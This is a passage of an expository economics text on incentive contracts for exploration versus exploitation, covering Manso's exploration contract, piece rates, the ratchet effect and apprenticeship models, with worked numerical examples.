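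A simpler method removes the extra log k. Li (2026), in *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits*, proves that it is enough to pick about √k options at random, split half the time equally among them and spend the other half on whichever has the highest reward. With 100 options and 1,000 periods, the learner would use ten options 50 times each and then the leader 500 times. The method needs no estimate of the final reward, and its factor is below 7√k. A more complex version achieves the best order of growth for every β without being given β.

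Noise limits these gains. If each observed reward can be wrong by up to a fixed percentage, an algorithm that knows neither β nor the scale of rewards incurs a penalty that grows slowly with the number of options, k. If the errors are random and don't shrink when the rewards are small, Li shows that no algorithm can guarantee a factor better than order k, which a learner can get by choosing one option at random and staying with it. A worker judging a new method by a few noisy results is closer to this case than to the noiseless one.

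### Whether staying put is a mistake

A learner can also stay with a worse method because it judges every method by present results. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, called this a *competency trap*. When an inferior procedure gives good results, an organisation uses it more and gets better at it, and so never practises the superior procedure enough to make it rewarding. March likewise observed that growing competence at existing procedures makes experimenting with others less attractive.

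The skilled cutter falls into the trap if he only compares 10 with 6. Over 100 periods he produces 1,000 units with the old method, 364 fewer than the 1,364 he would have produced with the new one. With eight periods left, the same choice would be right, so an observer cannot tell from his behaviour alone whether he has made a mistake.

Levitt and March note that improving quickly at a new routine makes the trap less likely. If the new method gained 2 per use instead of 1, the skilled cutter would break even after five periods instead of nine. But learning quickly which routine to prefer makes the trap more likely, because an organisation may settle on a favourite before it has had time to become good at the alternatives.

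Foresight does not remove the bias altogether. Denrell and Le Mens (2020) compared options whose payoffs start low and rise with practice to options of equal expected value whose payoffs start high and fall. They found that even a rational learner following the best possible strategy comes to prefer the options that start high. This happens because someone who overrates a method keeps using it and discovers the mistake, while someone who gives up on a slow starter never sees how good it would have become. A manager who finds that slow-starting methods are underused therefore can't conclude that anyone was short-sighted.

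Whether a skilled worker should try a new method often depends on how much time remains. In the earlier example, the new method levels off at either 9 or 14. If the skilled cutter keeps his old skill while he tries it, he loses 11 and goes back if it levels off at 9. If it rises to 14, he gains 44 over 20 periods but only 12 over 12 periods. He should therefore try it with 20 periods left if the chance of reaching 14 is above 20 percent, and with 12 periods left only if the chance is above 48 percent. With nine or fewer left, he should stay with the old die even if he is certain that the new one is better. For an employee, the periods that count are those in which he will be paid for the improvement.

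Li finds a similar effect of short horizons when there are many options. With k options and T periods, the best achievable factor is proportional to √k + k/T, so when T is below √k, the shortage of time matters more than the difficulty of telling the options apart. A deterministic algorithm with fewer periods than options can guarantee nothing, because it has to leave some option untried, and that option may be the only good one.

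## When pay for present output discourages exploration

A new method yields less than the known one at first, so a worker on a piece rate who tries it initially earns less. If he is patient and is paid for every success, early or late, he also collects the piece rate on the successes that exploring brings. This casts doubt on the usual argument against paying for present output, which assumes that he will not collect enough of the later gain to make up for the early loss, and will therefore keep to the known method even when exploring would make him and the principal jointly better off.

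In the two-method example, suppose for the moment that both methods cost the agent 1 in effort per period. The known method raises his chance of success by 0.25 compared with shirking, so it is worth the effort only at a piece rate of 4 or more. At exactly 4, his expected pay less effort is

known method twice: 4 × 1 − 2 = 2.00

exploring plan: 4 × 1.085 − 2 = 2.34

He explores even though the principal pays him only for output. Trying the new method lowers his expected pay by 0.20 in the first period and raises it by 0.54 in the second. A higher pay rate increases both amounts in proportion, so it does not change his choice. Moderate impatience does not change it either, since he would forgo exploring only if his discount factor were below 0.37.

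Paying more for early successes than for late ones pushes the agent towards the known method because, as Manso points out, that method is more likely to produce an early success. But the effect is weak here. If the principal pays 4 for a second-period success, he would have to pay 10.80 for a first-period one to stop this agent exploring, which is more than the success is worth to the principal.

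### Effort that only the agent bears

The result changes when the new method costs 1.5 per period, as in the original example. At a rate of 4, exploring leaves the agent with about 1.62, while the known method still leaves him with 2.00, so he does not explore.

The agent receives 40 percent of the extra output from exploring but bears all of the extra effort. That output is worth 0.85 and the effort costs 0.725, so he needs about 85 percent of the output, or a piece rate of about 8.53, before he will explore. The principal would then keep about 1.60, compared with 6 if he pays 4 and accepts the known method. A piece rate can therefore induce exploration here, but the principal would not want to use it, because he would give up 4.40 to raise the joint surplus by 0.125. Most of that loss is higher pay for successes that the agent would have produced anyway.

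The extra effort does not have to be large to discourage exploration. At a rate of 4, the agent explores only if the new method costs him less than about 1.23 per period. Some people, however, find new methods more interesting than old ones. Manso allows for an agent who dislikes monotonous work, and an ordinary piece rate may lead such an agent to explore more than the principal wants.

The same conflict arises when the agent is eager to work. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, an investor pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of success. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur bears the cost of devising each new approach, so he stays too long with the ones he has. Suppose a new approach would cost 2 to devise and add 3 to the project's expected value. It is worth devising, but an entrepreneur with a half share would receive only 1.5, which is less than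 his cost. When the problem's difficulty is known, the investor does best to offer a larger share for early success, because an approach devised early remains available for the rest of the project.

### How long the agent can collect

An agent who will leave after one period gets no later benefit from exploring. The new method gives him 0.05 fewer expected successes and takes 0.5 more effort, and raising the piece rate only increases his loss from using it. He will not explore at any piece rate, even if the two methods take equal effort.

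If the agent stays for three periods instead of two, and returns to the known method if his second trial of the new one fails, the piece rate needed for exploration falls from 8.53 to about 4.03. The principal then expects to keep about 10.29 from exploration, compared with 9 from paying 4 for the known method, so exploration under a plain piece rate becomes worthwhile for both of them.

The table gives the agent's expected pay less effort at a rate of 4, with the new method costing 1.5.

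| Situation | Known method | Exploring plan | Rate needed for exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 1.00 | 0.30 | None is enough |
| Two periods | 2.00 | 1.62 | 8.53 |
| Two periods, dismissal after a first failure | 1.50 | 1.07 | 11.25 |
| Three periods | 3.00 | 2.99 | 4.03 |

An agent who is dismissed after a failure loses the chance to go back to the known method. Since he is more likely to fail with the new method, the threat of dismissal discourages him from trying it. The piece rate needed to persuade him is then 11.25, which is more than a success is worth.

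The threat of dismissal also deters shirking, since a shirker fails 75 percent of the time, so its overall effect on exploration is ambiguous. Manso finds that if the agent is mainly tempted to shirk, a principal who wants exploration should dismiss him more readily than is profitable once the failure has happened. If the agent is mainly tempted to use the known method, the principal should keep him on even when dismissing him after a failure would be more profitable.

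Evidence on company managers fits the argument about horizons. Manso cites studies that found short-termism was more common among chief executives close to retirement. He also cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would pass up a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. But the survey answers may not reflect short horizons, since a manager may fear missing a quarterly target even if he expects to stay for decades.

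### Risk, and gains that go to others

Exploring also makes income less certain. In the two-period example, it raises the chance of two successes from 25 to 36 percent and the chance of none from 25 to 27.5 percent. A risk-averse agent gives more weight to the second change. But if exploring takes no extra effort and the rate is 4, he still explores unless a second payment of 4 is worth less to him than about 23 percent of the first. Only strong risk aversion would stop him by itself. Risk aversion matters more when the extra effort of exploring has already made the choice close.

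People may not explore, even when they keep all their own output, if some of the gains go to others. Suppose two self-employed cutters work side by side and each can copy the other's discovery in the second period. A cutter who explores gains 0.125 compared with using the known method twice. If he lets his neighbour explore instead, he gains 1.125, because he gives up nothing in the first period, so each would prefer the other to go first. If both have a discount factor of 0.8, neither will explore for his own benefit, even though the pair would be 0.8 better off if one of them did.

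Ederer and Manso describe a model by Bolton and Harris in which several people face the same unknown option and experiment too little because each can learn from the others. They also cite Nelson's 1959 argument that explorers capture only part of the value of what they find. Piece rates based on individual output do not solve this problem. Paying workers partly for their joint success helps, because the explorer then shares in what his colleagues gain by copying him.

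### Work that the principal cannot measure

So far the agent has explored by producing with a new method, and even a failed trial could have earned him a payment. But exploration is often a separate activity, such as spending an hour adjusting a die on scrap material, that produces nothing the principal can count. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how to pay someone who divides his attention between work that is easy to measure and work that is not. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

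In the model, how burdensome the agent finds his work depends only on the total attention he gives it, and he is content to work up to a certain limit without extra pay. Suppose that a cutter will willingly work eight hours. On a fixed wage, he does not mind how he divides them, so he will spend an hour on testing if the owner asks. Under any piece rate, that hour costs him an hour's piece-rate earnings, so he spends all his time cutting. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, a fixed wage is better than any piece rate, even if the agent is risk-neutral.

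Exploration is rarely essential in that sense, because the known method has some value without it. Some agents also won't put in effort for a fixed wage. The agent in the two-method example would shirk, leaving the principal with at most 5, compared with 6 from a piece rate of 4. The argument is strongest for people who like their work and whose employers mainly need to avoid distracting them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat cases in which the agent does some of the unmeasured work anyway. If output is measurable without error, the best piece rate is

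B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more production and a little more exploration. C₁₂ is the amount by which more production raises the agent's marginal cost of exploring, and C₂₂ is the amount by which more exploration raises it. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 6 and C₂₂ = 1, the best rate is 7 if C₁₂ is 0.5, because the two activities compete for the agent's energy. If C₁₂ is −0.5, so that producing makes exploring easier, the best rate is 13. A stronger reward for output can thus encourage exploration when people get their ideas in the course of production.

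Another remedy is to divide the work between jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A workshop could pay most cutters by the piece and give one a fixed wage to test dies. It would then help that discoveries are easy to copy, because the other cutters could adopt whatever worked.

The effect of pay for present output also depends on who owns the future value of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that fast-food franchisees pay at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also owns the future value of his restaurant, so keeping a large share of present sales does not lead him to neglect that value. By the same reasoning, pay for present output does less harm when the agent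 will own the value of what he learns.

### Who collects the return to training

Workers keep their skills when they change jobs, but they do not always receive the full return on them. Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so only at the firm that provides it. In a competitive labour market, as *Do Some Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* explains, an employer must pay a worker with general training his new market value or lose him. The worker therefore receives all the benefit of the training and has to bear all the cost.

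Suppose training reduces a worker's output by 10 this year and raises it by 4 in each of the next five years. If the skill is general, rival firms will bid his wage up by 4, so his employer gains nothing and will not pay for the training. The worker gains 20 at a cost of 10 and should be willing to earn 10 less while he learns. If the skill is specific to the firm, no rival will bid for it. A worker who paid for the training could lose his investment if he were fired, and an employer who paid could lose it if the worker quit, so each has a reason to make the other pay part of the cost.

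Competition is often weaker than this. In *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, Acemoglu and Pischke show that firms may pay for general training when labour market frictions compress wages, so that wages rise less with skill than output does. If the trained worker's market wage rises by 3 a year instead of 4, his employer keeps 1 a year and would contribute up to 5 of the cost, but the worker's own return falls from 20 to 15. Compression thus gives the employer a reason to pay for learning but weakens the worker's reason. According to *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004), firms may also pay without relative wage compression, though compression increases their incentive.

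Becker's worker must be able to afford the lower pay. Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, study a novice who has no money, cannot borrow and can leave at any time with what he has learned. The expert teaches him gradually and keeps everything the novice produces in the meantime, because a novice who was taught everything at once would leave without paying.

The mathematics is short if time is continuous. Let a fully trained novice produce 1 per year, let r be the interest rate and let training last T years. With t years of training behind him, the novice stays only if full knowledge at the end is worth at least as much to him as leaving with what he has. The most the expert can have taught him by then is enough to produce

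e^(−r(T−t))

per year. This grows at rate r, so each year's output has the same present value, and the expert's total is T × e^(−rT). That is largest when T = 1/r. The novice then starts with enough knowledge to produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of full output, which he receives free. The published version, *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), calls this the "1/e rule".

The apprenticeship lasts ten years at an interest rate of 10 percent and twenty years at 5 percent, although the training could technically be immediate. Patience helps the agent explore in the two-method example, but here it lengthens the delay, because a patient novice will wait longer for the rest of the knowledge. The delay wastes about 26 percent of the value that immediate training would create.

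Fudenberg and Rayo (2017), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, also let the expert decide how hard the novice works. In return for training, the novice works excessive hours and does menial tasks that teach him nothing. They cite a study in which American surgical residents spent an average of 98 hours a week in hospital, about 20 of them on menial work. Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo (2021), in *Working to Learn*, find that when novices can learn only by working, efficient contracts have them learn as fast as is feasible at first, and the expert slows their learning only later. In all these models, the novice accepts low pay in order to learn, and the expert, who profits from the novice's present output, delays the learning.

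An expert may also slow training because he fears competition from the person he trains. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) adds an employer who wants the knowledge passed on and can pay for it, but cannot write an enforceable contract about how much the expert teaches. In the best arrangement, the expert provides as much training as possible without payment in the first period. After that, the employer compensates him for his future losses from each round of training as soon as the employer sees that it has happened. If the parties are only moderately patient, the expert never passes on everything he knows. If he is going to retire, he finishes the training by then, because a skilled successor can no longer harm him.

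Machines that take over simple tasks can remove the work novices do in exchange for training. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo consider the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training remains at least as profitable as before AI. At a ratio of 2, a novice must start at half of full output to be useful, instead of 37 percent, so the expert has less training left to sell. By the arithmetic above, training at a 10 percent interest rate would shrink from ten years to about seven.

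Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, finds that automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can slow later growth, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Growth can slow because automation moves novices away from the most productive experts. Those experts cannot charge novices for a place, so they do not fully account for the future income it would create. The opposite can happen in Ide's model if automation reduces supervision enough for experts to take on more novices.

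### Paying for improvement

If a temporary fall in output discourages people from trying a new method, a principal might pay for improvement instead of the level of output. Suppose the principal pays a cutter a fixed wage, plus b for every unit by which output rises from the previous period and minus b for every unit by which it falls. The cutter then loses no money overall from a temporary fall, because he earns back each deduction as his output recovers.

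But the scheme also removes most of the reward for producing more. An extra unit today earns b but raises next period's standard, which reduces the next bonus by b. With a discount factor of 0.9, only a tenth of the incentive remains. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. An agent holds back because good results today will bring a tougher standard or a lower rate tomorrow. Over five periods, a cutter who does not discount future pay earns the same total bonus of 4b whether he raises output from 10 to 14 at once or waits until the last period. The owner gets 70 units in the first case and 54 in the second. The cutter could double his bonus by deliberately producing only 6 units in the period before the scheme begins.

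Paying for improvement can also cause too much switching. The skilled cutter from the earlier example, who gets 10 from his old die, reaches 11 in his sixth period with the new one. With six periods left, he would switch and collect a bonus of b, although his total output would be 9 units lower than if he had kept the old die.

Limited liability may prevent the owner from making deductions large enough to offset the bonuses. Without deductions, a cutter can alternate between 6 and 10 units and collect 4b each time output returns to 10. A fixed baseline avoids these problems once it is in place, but pay above a fixed baseline is a piece rate minus a constant, so it gives the same incentive to explore as the piece rate. The cutter also still gains by holding back while the owner measures the baseline.

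The ratchet effect can arise whenever the principal resets pay after seeing results, even without a formula. In the two-method example with short-term contracts, an early success with the new method raises its chance of succeeding again to 0.8. The principal can then keep the agent working for only 2.73 per success, which leaves the agent 0.68 after effort. After a failure, the principal has to pay 4 to get the agent to use the known method, which leaves the agent 1.00. The agent is therefore worse off in the second period after a success than after a failure.

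A bonus for first-period success cannot solve this problem because it encourages use of the known method, and a bonus for first-period failure encourages shirking. Manso proves that when the new method requires enough extra effort, as it does here, no sequence of short-term contracts can induce exploration.

Even when a promise to pay for failure is binding, an agent could destroy his first-period output to collect the payment, a problem Manso considers. A contract can deter him by promising a large enough reward for succeeding in both periods, because he loses his chance at that reward if he destroys the first success.

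## A contract that rewards exploration

A reward for succeeding twice is the main instrument in the contract that Manso derives for a principal who wants exploration, and it also stops the agent from destroying output. An agent whose new method worked the first time will probably succeed again, while one who first succeeded by luck or with the known method is less likely to. The principal can therefore use the second result as evidence of what the agent did in the first period.

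### Six wages and 27 plans

Because the principal sees only success or failure in each of the two periods, a contract consists of six wages. The principal pays w(S) or w(F) after the first period, depending on its result, and w(SS), w(SF), w(FS) or w(FF) after the second, depending on both results in order. Under limited liability, no wage can be negative. The agent has no other income that the contract must match.

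A plan specifies what the agent does first, what he does after a success and what he does after a failure. With three choices at each point (the known method, the new method or shirking), there are 27 plans. To induce one of them, the principal looks for the wages with the lowest expected total such that, for every other plan,

expected wages − effort under the chosen plan ≥ expected wages − effort under the other plan.

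Expected wages are a weighted sum of the six wages, with probabilities as the weights. For the exploring plan in the two-method example, the sum is

0.45w(S) + 0.55w(F) + 0.36w(SS) + 0.09w(SF) + 0.275w(FS) + 0.275w(FF).

Minimising such a sum under conditions of the same form is a *linear programme*, which standard methods solve exactly. The principal finds the cheapest contract for each plan, then picks the plan that leaves him the most profit.

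### The contract for the known method

If the principal wants the known method in both periods, the cheapest contract pays nothing for failure, because paying for failure would reward shirking. In the second period it pays

w(SS) = w(FS) = c₁/(p₁ − p₀),

where c₁ is the effort cost of the known method, p₁ its chance of success and p₀ the chance of success when shirking. In the example this is 4. The wage for a first success, w(S), is also 4, unless the new method takes so little effort that the agent would try it uninvited, in which case the principal adds a premium for early success. At an effort cost of 1.5 no premium is necessary, so the best contract for exploitation is simply the piece rate of 4, which leaves the principal 6.00.

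### The contract for exploration

Manso shows that four of the wages for the exploring plan are zero in a case like this one. The principal pays nothing for a second-period failure, w(SF) or w(FF), because that would again reward shirking. He pays nothing for a first-period success, w(S), because the known method is more likely to produce one and because waiting for the second result gives him better evidence. The wage for a first-period failure, w(F), is also zero here, although it is positive in some other cases.

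The two positive wages have separate purposes. After a failure, the agent should go back to the known method, so w(FS) is 4, the ordinary price of effort. The reward for two successes has to make the exploring plan at least as attractive as its closest competitor, which is to shirk in the first period and use the known method in the second. Exploring takes 1.725 more effort than that. It also gives the agent a smaller chance of collecting the wage of 4 for recovering from a failure, 0.275 instead of 0.375, which costs him another 0.4. In return, it raises his chance of two successes from 0.125 to 0.36. Therefore

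w(SS) = (1.725 + 0.4)/(0.36 − 0.125) ≈ 9.04.

| Results in order | Chance when exploring | Chance with the known method twice | Chance when shirking first, then using the known method | Pay at a piece rate of 4 | Pay for exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 8 | 9.04 |
| Success, failure | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 4 | 4 |
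| Failure, failure | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

Under the exploration contract, unlike the piece rate, pay depends on the order of the results. An agent who fails and then succeeds earns 4, while one who succeeds and then fails earns nothing. A success followed by a failure is much more common under the known method than under exploration, so paying for it would mostly reward agents for using the known method.

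To check the contract, compare what the agent gets from different plans under it.

| Plan | Expected pay | Effort | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring plan | 4.36 | 2.73 | 1.63 |
| Same, but shirking after a failure | 3.81 | 2.18 | 1.63 |
| Shirking first, then the known method | 2.63 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Shirking twice | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Known method twice | 3.26 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| New method twice, whatever the first result | 3.62 | 3.00 | 0.62 |

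The exploring plan ties with two plans that involve shirking, and as usual in this literature, an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. These ties are the binding constraints. Lowering w(FS) would make the agent shirk after a failure, and lowering w(SS) would make the agent shirk at the start. The known method is not a close competitor here, and would become one only if the new method's effort cost were above about 1.98.

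The principal expects output worth 10.85 and pays 4.36, so he keeps about 6.49. He would keep 6.00 with the known method, and 1.60 if he induced exploration with a plain piece rate of 8.53. He therefore gains about 0.49 by choosing exploration over the known method, although exploration adds only 0.125 to the joint surplus. The rest comes from the agent, whose gain falls from 2.00 to 1.63. A principal can therefore want exploration even when it slightly reduces the joint surplus. If a success were worth 8.2, exploration would reduce the joint surplus from 6.20 to 6.17 but raise the amount the principal keeps from 4.20 to 4.54.

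### When it pays to reward early failure

If the agent is tempted by the known method, the principal has to pay for results that distinguish it from exploration. He can raise the reward for two successes or pay for a failure in the first period. Manso calls exploration *radical* when the early failure is the better evidence:

(1 − E[p₂])/(1 − p₁) ≥ E[p₂]E[p₂|S]/p₁².

The left side is the chance of a first failure under exploration divided by the chance of one under the known method. The right side is the same ratio for two successes. In the two-method example, the ratios are 1.1 and 1.44, so exploration is *moderate*, and paying for early failure would be an expensive way to encourage it.

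In Manso's example, where the new method's chance of success starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.7 after a success, the ratios are 1.4 and 0.84. Two successes are more likely under the known method, so a larger reward for them would push the agent toward that method. If each method has an effort cost of 1, the formulas give a payment of 0.67 for a first-period failure, 4 for a success after that failure and 13.33 for two successes. An agent who fails twice gets 0.67, and one who succeeds and then fails gets nothing. The reward for two successes has to rise with the payment for failure because an agent who shirks collects the failure payment more often than one who works.

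A principal would seldom want this contract in a two-period job. A radical method can yield more total successes than the known method only if the known method succeeds more than half the time. This follows from the definition of radical exploration and the earlier test for whether exploration is worthwhile. In Manso's illustration, the known method succeeds exactly half the time, so a radical method cannot yield more successes.

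### Why a series of short-term contracts fails

After an early success, the principal needs to pay only 2.73 to keep the agent working. The exploration contract promises 9.04, and breaking that promise would save him about 5.05 on average. An agent who expects him to break it will treat the promised 9.04 as 2.73.

A larger payment in the first period could not make up for it. The agent would prefer the new method to shirking only if a first success paid at least 7.82 more than a first failure, but he would prefer it to the known method only if a first failure paid at least 9.68 more than a first success. No pair of wages satisfies both conditions. By Manso's formula, short-term contracts could work only if the new method took less than about 1.02 times as much effort as the known one, and here it takes 1.5 times as much. Even below that threshold, a long-term contract is cheaper.

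Exploitation needs no such promise, because the principal would choose to offer the piece rate of 4 at the start of each period anyway.

Manso suggests that when employees have no written long-term contract, a firm's reputation can take the place of a binding promise, provided employees believe in it. He recounts how Bank of America used 25 branches as laboratories for new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30 percent. In the first year, only 10 percent of the team's experiments failed. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win the bank's acceptance, and would not get it if they failed too often.

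### Dismissal and protection from failure

Critics of generous treatment after failure worry that it protects people who did not try. The worry is justified in the two-method example, where shirking is the main temptation. If the principal adds a severance payment of 1 after a first failure and changes nothing else, the explorer's expected pay rises by 0.55 and the shirker's by 0.75, so the agent shirks. To restore the incentive, the principal would have to raise the reward for two successes to about 9.89. The severance payment and the higher reward together would cost him 0.86.

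Even the wage of 4 for recovering from a failure makes shirking more attractive. If the contract paid nothing more once the agent had failed, he would spend the second period shirking and still succeed a quarter of the time. But shirking at the start would become riskier for him, so 8.19 would be enough for two successes. The principal would keep 6.53, slightly more than the 6.49 from the forgiving contract. The agent's gain would fall from 1.63 to 0.77, and the joint surplus from 8.125 to 7.30. (The same threat would raise the principal's profit from the known method to 6.25, so he would still prefer exploration.)

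This harsher contract also relies on commitment. Once the agent has failed, both parties would be better off returning to a wage of 4, which would give the principal 3 instead of 2.5 and the agent 1 instead of nothing. An agent who expects this will not take the threat seriously.

Dismissal has the same effect on the agent as ending his pay, but its cost to the principal depends on who replaces him. If the job stayed vacant, the principal would keep only 5.15, so he should not dismiss the agent. With an unpaid replacement who produced as much as an idle agent, the principal would again keep 6.53. Job security is more useful when the agent is tempted mainly to use the known method rather than to shirk.

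### Feedback on early results

Sometimes the principal can judge early results better than the agent. A venture capitalist, for example, may know more than an entrepreneur about whether a prototype will sell. Manso shows that a principal who wants exploration has to share such information. The exploring plan requires the agent to continue after a success and switch after a failure, so the agent needs to know which one occurred.

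For exploitation, however, the principal profits from hiding the first result. Suppose the contract pays 10.38 at the end for two successes and 0.45 for exactly one. An agent who knew he had already failed would give up, since he could earn at most 0.45, but one who doesn't know keeps using the known method. His gain is 0.82, slightly more than he could get by shirking or by using the new method. Expected pay is about 2.82 instead of 4, and the principal keeps 7.18.

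That is more than the principal can earn from exploration. In this example, then, a principal who could hide results from the agent would do so and have the agent use the known method. Exploration is the principal's best choice only because the agent sees the results.

### Stock options, severance pay and tenure

Manso interprets several disputed features of executive pay as parts of an exploration contract. Suppose a firm pays no dividends until the end and gives its manager options to buy shares at a price that reflects one success. If the manager cannot use the options before the end of the second period, they are worth something only after two successes, like w(SS). After an early failure, they would be worthless even if the manager then succeeded, so the firm lowers the purchase price. This is called *option repricing*, and it restores a reward for later success, like w(FS). If the firm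 instead dismisses the manager, a large severance payment, or *golden parachute*, can provide w(F).

In the two-method example, the contract needs the delayed options, and repricing if the manager is to keep working after a failure, but not a golden parachute. Such severance pay is useful when exploration is radical or, more generally, when a manager would otherwise stay with the known method to avoid being dismissed.

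*Managerial entrenchment*, meaning that shareholders find it hard to remove a manager, can serve as a promise not to dismiss him. A friendly board or ownership spread among many small shareholders has this effect. Academic tenure gives researchers similar protection. Venture capital finances a great deal of innovation with concentrated ownership, so it seems to be a counterexample. Manso replies that the partners who decide whether to stop a project effectively hold an option on it, so they tend to keep projects going too long. He adds that entrepreneurs earn most of their reward when the company is sold or goes public.

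He extends the argument to bankruptcy law. A law that quickly discharges debts leaves an entrepreneur something after failure, as w(F) does, while one that puts creditors first does not. Lenders and borrowers could agree on forgiving terms privately, but they would ignore the benefit to others who learn from the experiment. This gives a government some reason to impose such terms on everyone.

A firm that uses these practices may not have adopted them to encourage exploration, since a manager with influence over his board would want the same protection for himself. Manso treats the practices' effect on innovation as an empirical question, though he cites a laboratory experiment in which pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation.

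### What changes with more than two periods

In a two-period model, the principal gets only one further result after an early success. Klein (2016), in *The importance of being honest*, studied a continuous-time version in which the principal can wait for many. The agent can investigate a hypothesis honestly, produce fake successes by a known technique, or shirk. The principal values only the first honest success and cannot tell it from a fake. An honest success proves the hypothesis true, so the agent who achieved it is confident of achieving more.

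The principal can therefore withhold payment until the agent has produced several further successes. Suppose that honest work on a true hypothesis yields three successes a year on average and faking yields two. The chance of at least one more success within a year is 95 percent for the honest agent and 86 percent for one who keeps faking, so requiring one more success barely distinguishes them. The chance of at least five more is 18 percent for the honest agent and 5 percent for the faker. By requiring enough successes, the principal can make faking less attractive than shirking. He then has to pay the agent only enough to deter shirking, so the possibility of faking doesn't increase what he pays.

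Klein concludes that Manso was right about the value of later rewards, but that paying for early failure only makes sense in a model with few periods and few possible results, where early failure is useful because better evidence is unavailable. Klein's result has limits too, since no contract can keep the agent honest if faking produces successes faster than honest work on a true hypothesis. Klein also assumes that faking takes as much effort as honest work, whereas the known method in the two-method example takes less effort than the new one.

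The contract can also change if each period has more than two possible results. Manso notes that if only the new method can produce a very large early success, the principal may want to reward that success immediately. He expects such successes to be too rare for this to matter much in practice.

Even the preference for later rewards depends on the agent's alternatives. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the entrepreneur always wants to work, so the investor doesn't need to deter shirking. The investor therefore does best to reward early success more when the difficulty is known. This result depends on commitment. Without it, there is an equilibrium in which the entrepreneur's share stays constant. When the difficulty is unknown, both parties become more pessimistic as time passes without success, and the investor may raise the share for a while to keep the entrepreneur exploring.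 The resulting contract tolerates or even rewards early failure only for some beliefs about the difficulty. These results cover contracts under which the entrepreneur keeps adjusting how widely he searches, so they don't apply to simple deadlines.

### When the principal does not know the best plan

In Manso's model, the principal knows the chances of success well enough to decide that the agent should explore and to calculate the wages. Because two constraints bind exactly, a small error in these chances can make the contract fail. Suppose the agent knows that the new method has a 42 percent chance of being good, while the principal believes the chance is 7/16, or 43.75 percent. At a reward of 9.04, the agent then prefers to shirk in the first period, and the principal keeps 4.87 instead of 6.49. Raising the reward to 9.50 would prevent this, and would cost the principal only about 0.16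 if his estimate were correct. A cautious principal should therefore pay somewhat more than the formula requires.

A principal may also not know whether the new method is worth using and hire a manager to find out. In *Optimal Incentives for Corporate Innovation*, Celentani, Loveira and Ruiz-Verdú (2023) consider a manager who can do costly research, receives a private signal about the new method and then either adopts it or keeps the known one. The principal can't see the research or the signal, but can see which method the manager chose. This is often realistic, since shareholders can tell whether a firm has launched a new product.

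The best contract pays a flat salary if the manager keeps the known method, a bonus if he adopts the new one and succeeds, and nothing if he adopts it and fails. With c for the cost of research, g for the chance that the new method is good, λ for the chance that the signal is correct, and p(good) and p(bad) for the new method's two possible success rates,

bonus = c / [g(1 − g)(2λ − 1)(p(good) − p(bad))]

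salary = E[p₂] × bonus.

In the two-method example, suppose the research is one trial on scrap material, which gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and costs the manager 0.2, and that neither method takes further effort. The bonus is then 1.27 and the salary 0.57. If the manager adopts the new method without research, he expects 0.45 × 1.27 = 0.57. If he keeps the known method, he gets the salary of 0.57. If he does the research and follows the result, he expects 0.77 in pay, or 0.57 after the cost of the research. With a lower salary, he would do better to adopt the new method without research, and with a higher one, to keep the known method without research.

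A single bonus for success with either method would also work, but it would have to be 1.48, which would raise expected pay to 0.94. Part of that money would reward a manager who did no research and succeeded with the known method. The cheaper contract produces 0.635 expected successes and leaves the principal 5.58, compared with 0.5 and 5 from the known method alone.

This contract protects a manager who stays with the known method, but not one who tries the new method and fails. It differs from Manso's advice because research here comes before the decision, so a failure after adoption teaches nothing that anyone will use. The flat salary works only if the known method needs no hidden effort. Celentani and colleagues show that if hidden effort is needed, pay must also vary with the known method's results. With the effort costs of the original example, success with the known method would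 then have to pay 4 more than failure.

### When the principal does not know what is possible

Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, considers a principal who knows only some of the actions an agent could take and has no probabilities for the rest. Such a principal can look for the contract with the best *guarantee*, the profit he is sure to make whatever else the agent can do. Carroll (2015) had shown that in a single period, a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, gives the best guarantee.

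Suppose that the principal knows of one productive action, which yields 25 on average and costs the agent 4. At a share of 0.4, the agent would gain 0.4 × 25 − 4 = 6 from it. He will choose an unknown action only if it gives him at least as much, and since effort cannot cost less than nothing, that action must yield at least 6/0.4 = 15. The principal keeps 60 percent of output, so he is sure of at least 9. The general formulas, for an action with average output y and cost c, are

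best share = √(c/y)

guarantee = (√y − √c)².

A nonlinear contract can fail badly here because the agent may know an action that produces the results the principal pays for and little else.

In Liu's model, the principal can also learn by hiring a different agent in each period, seeing which action each one chooses and using that information in later contracts. Liu proves that the principal can still get the best guarantee by using a linear contract in every period, even though a more complicated contract might seem to reveal more.

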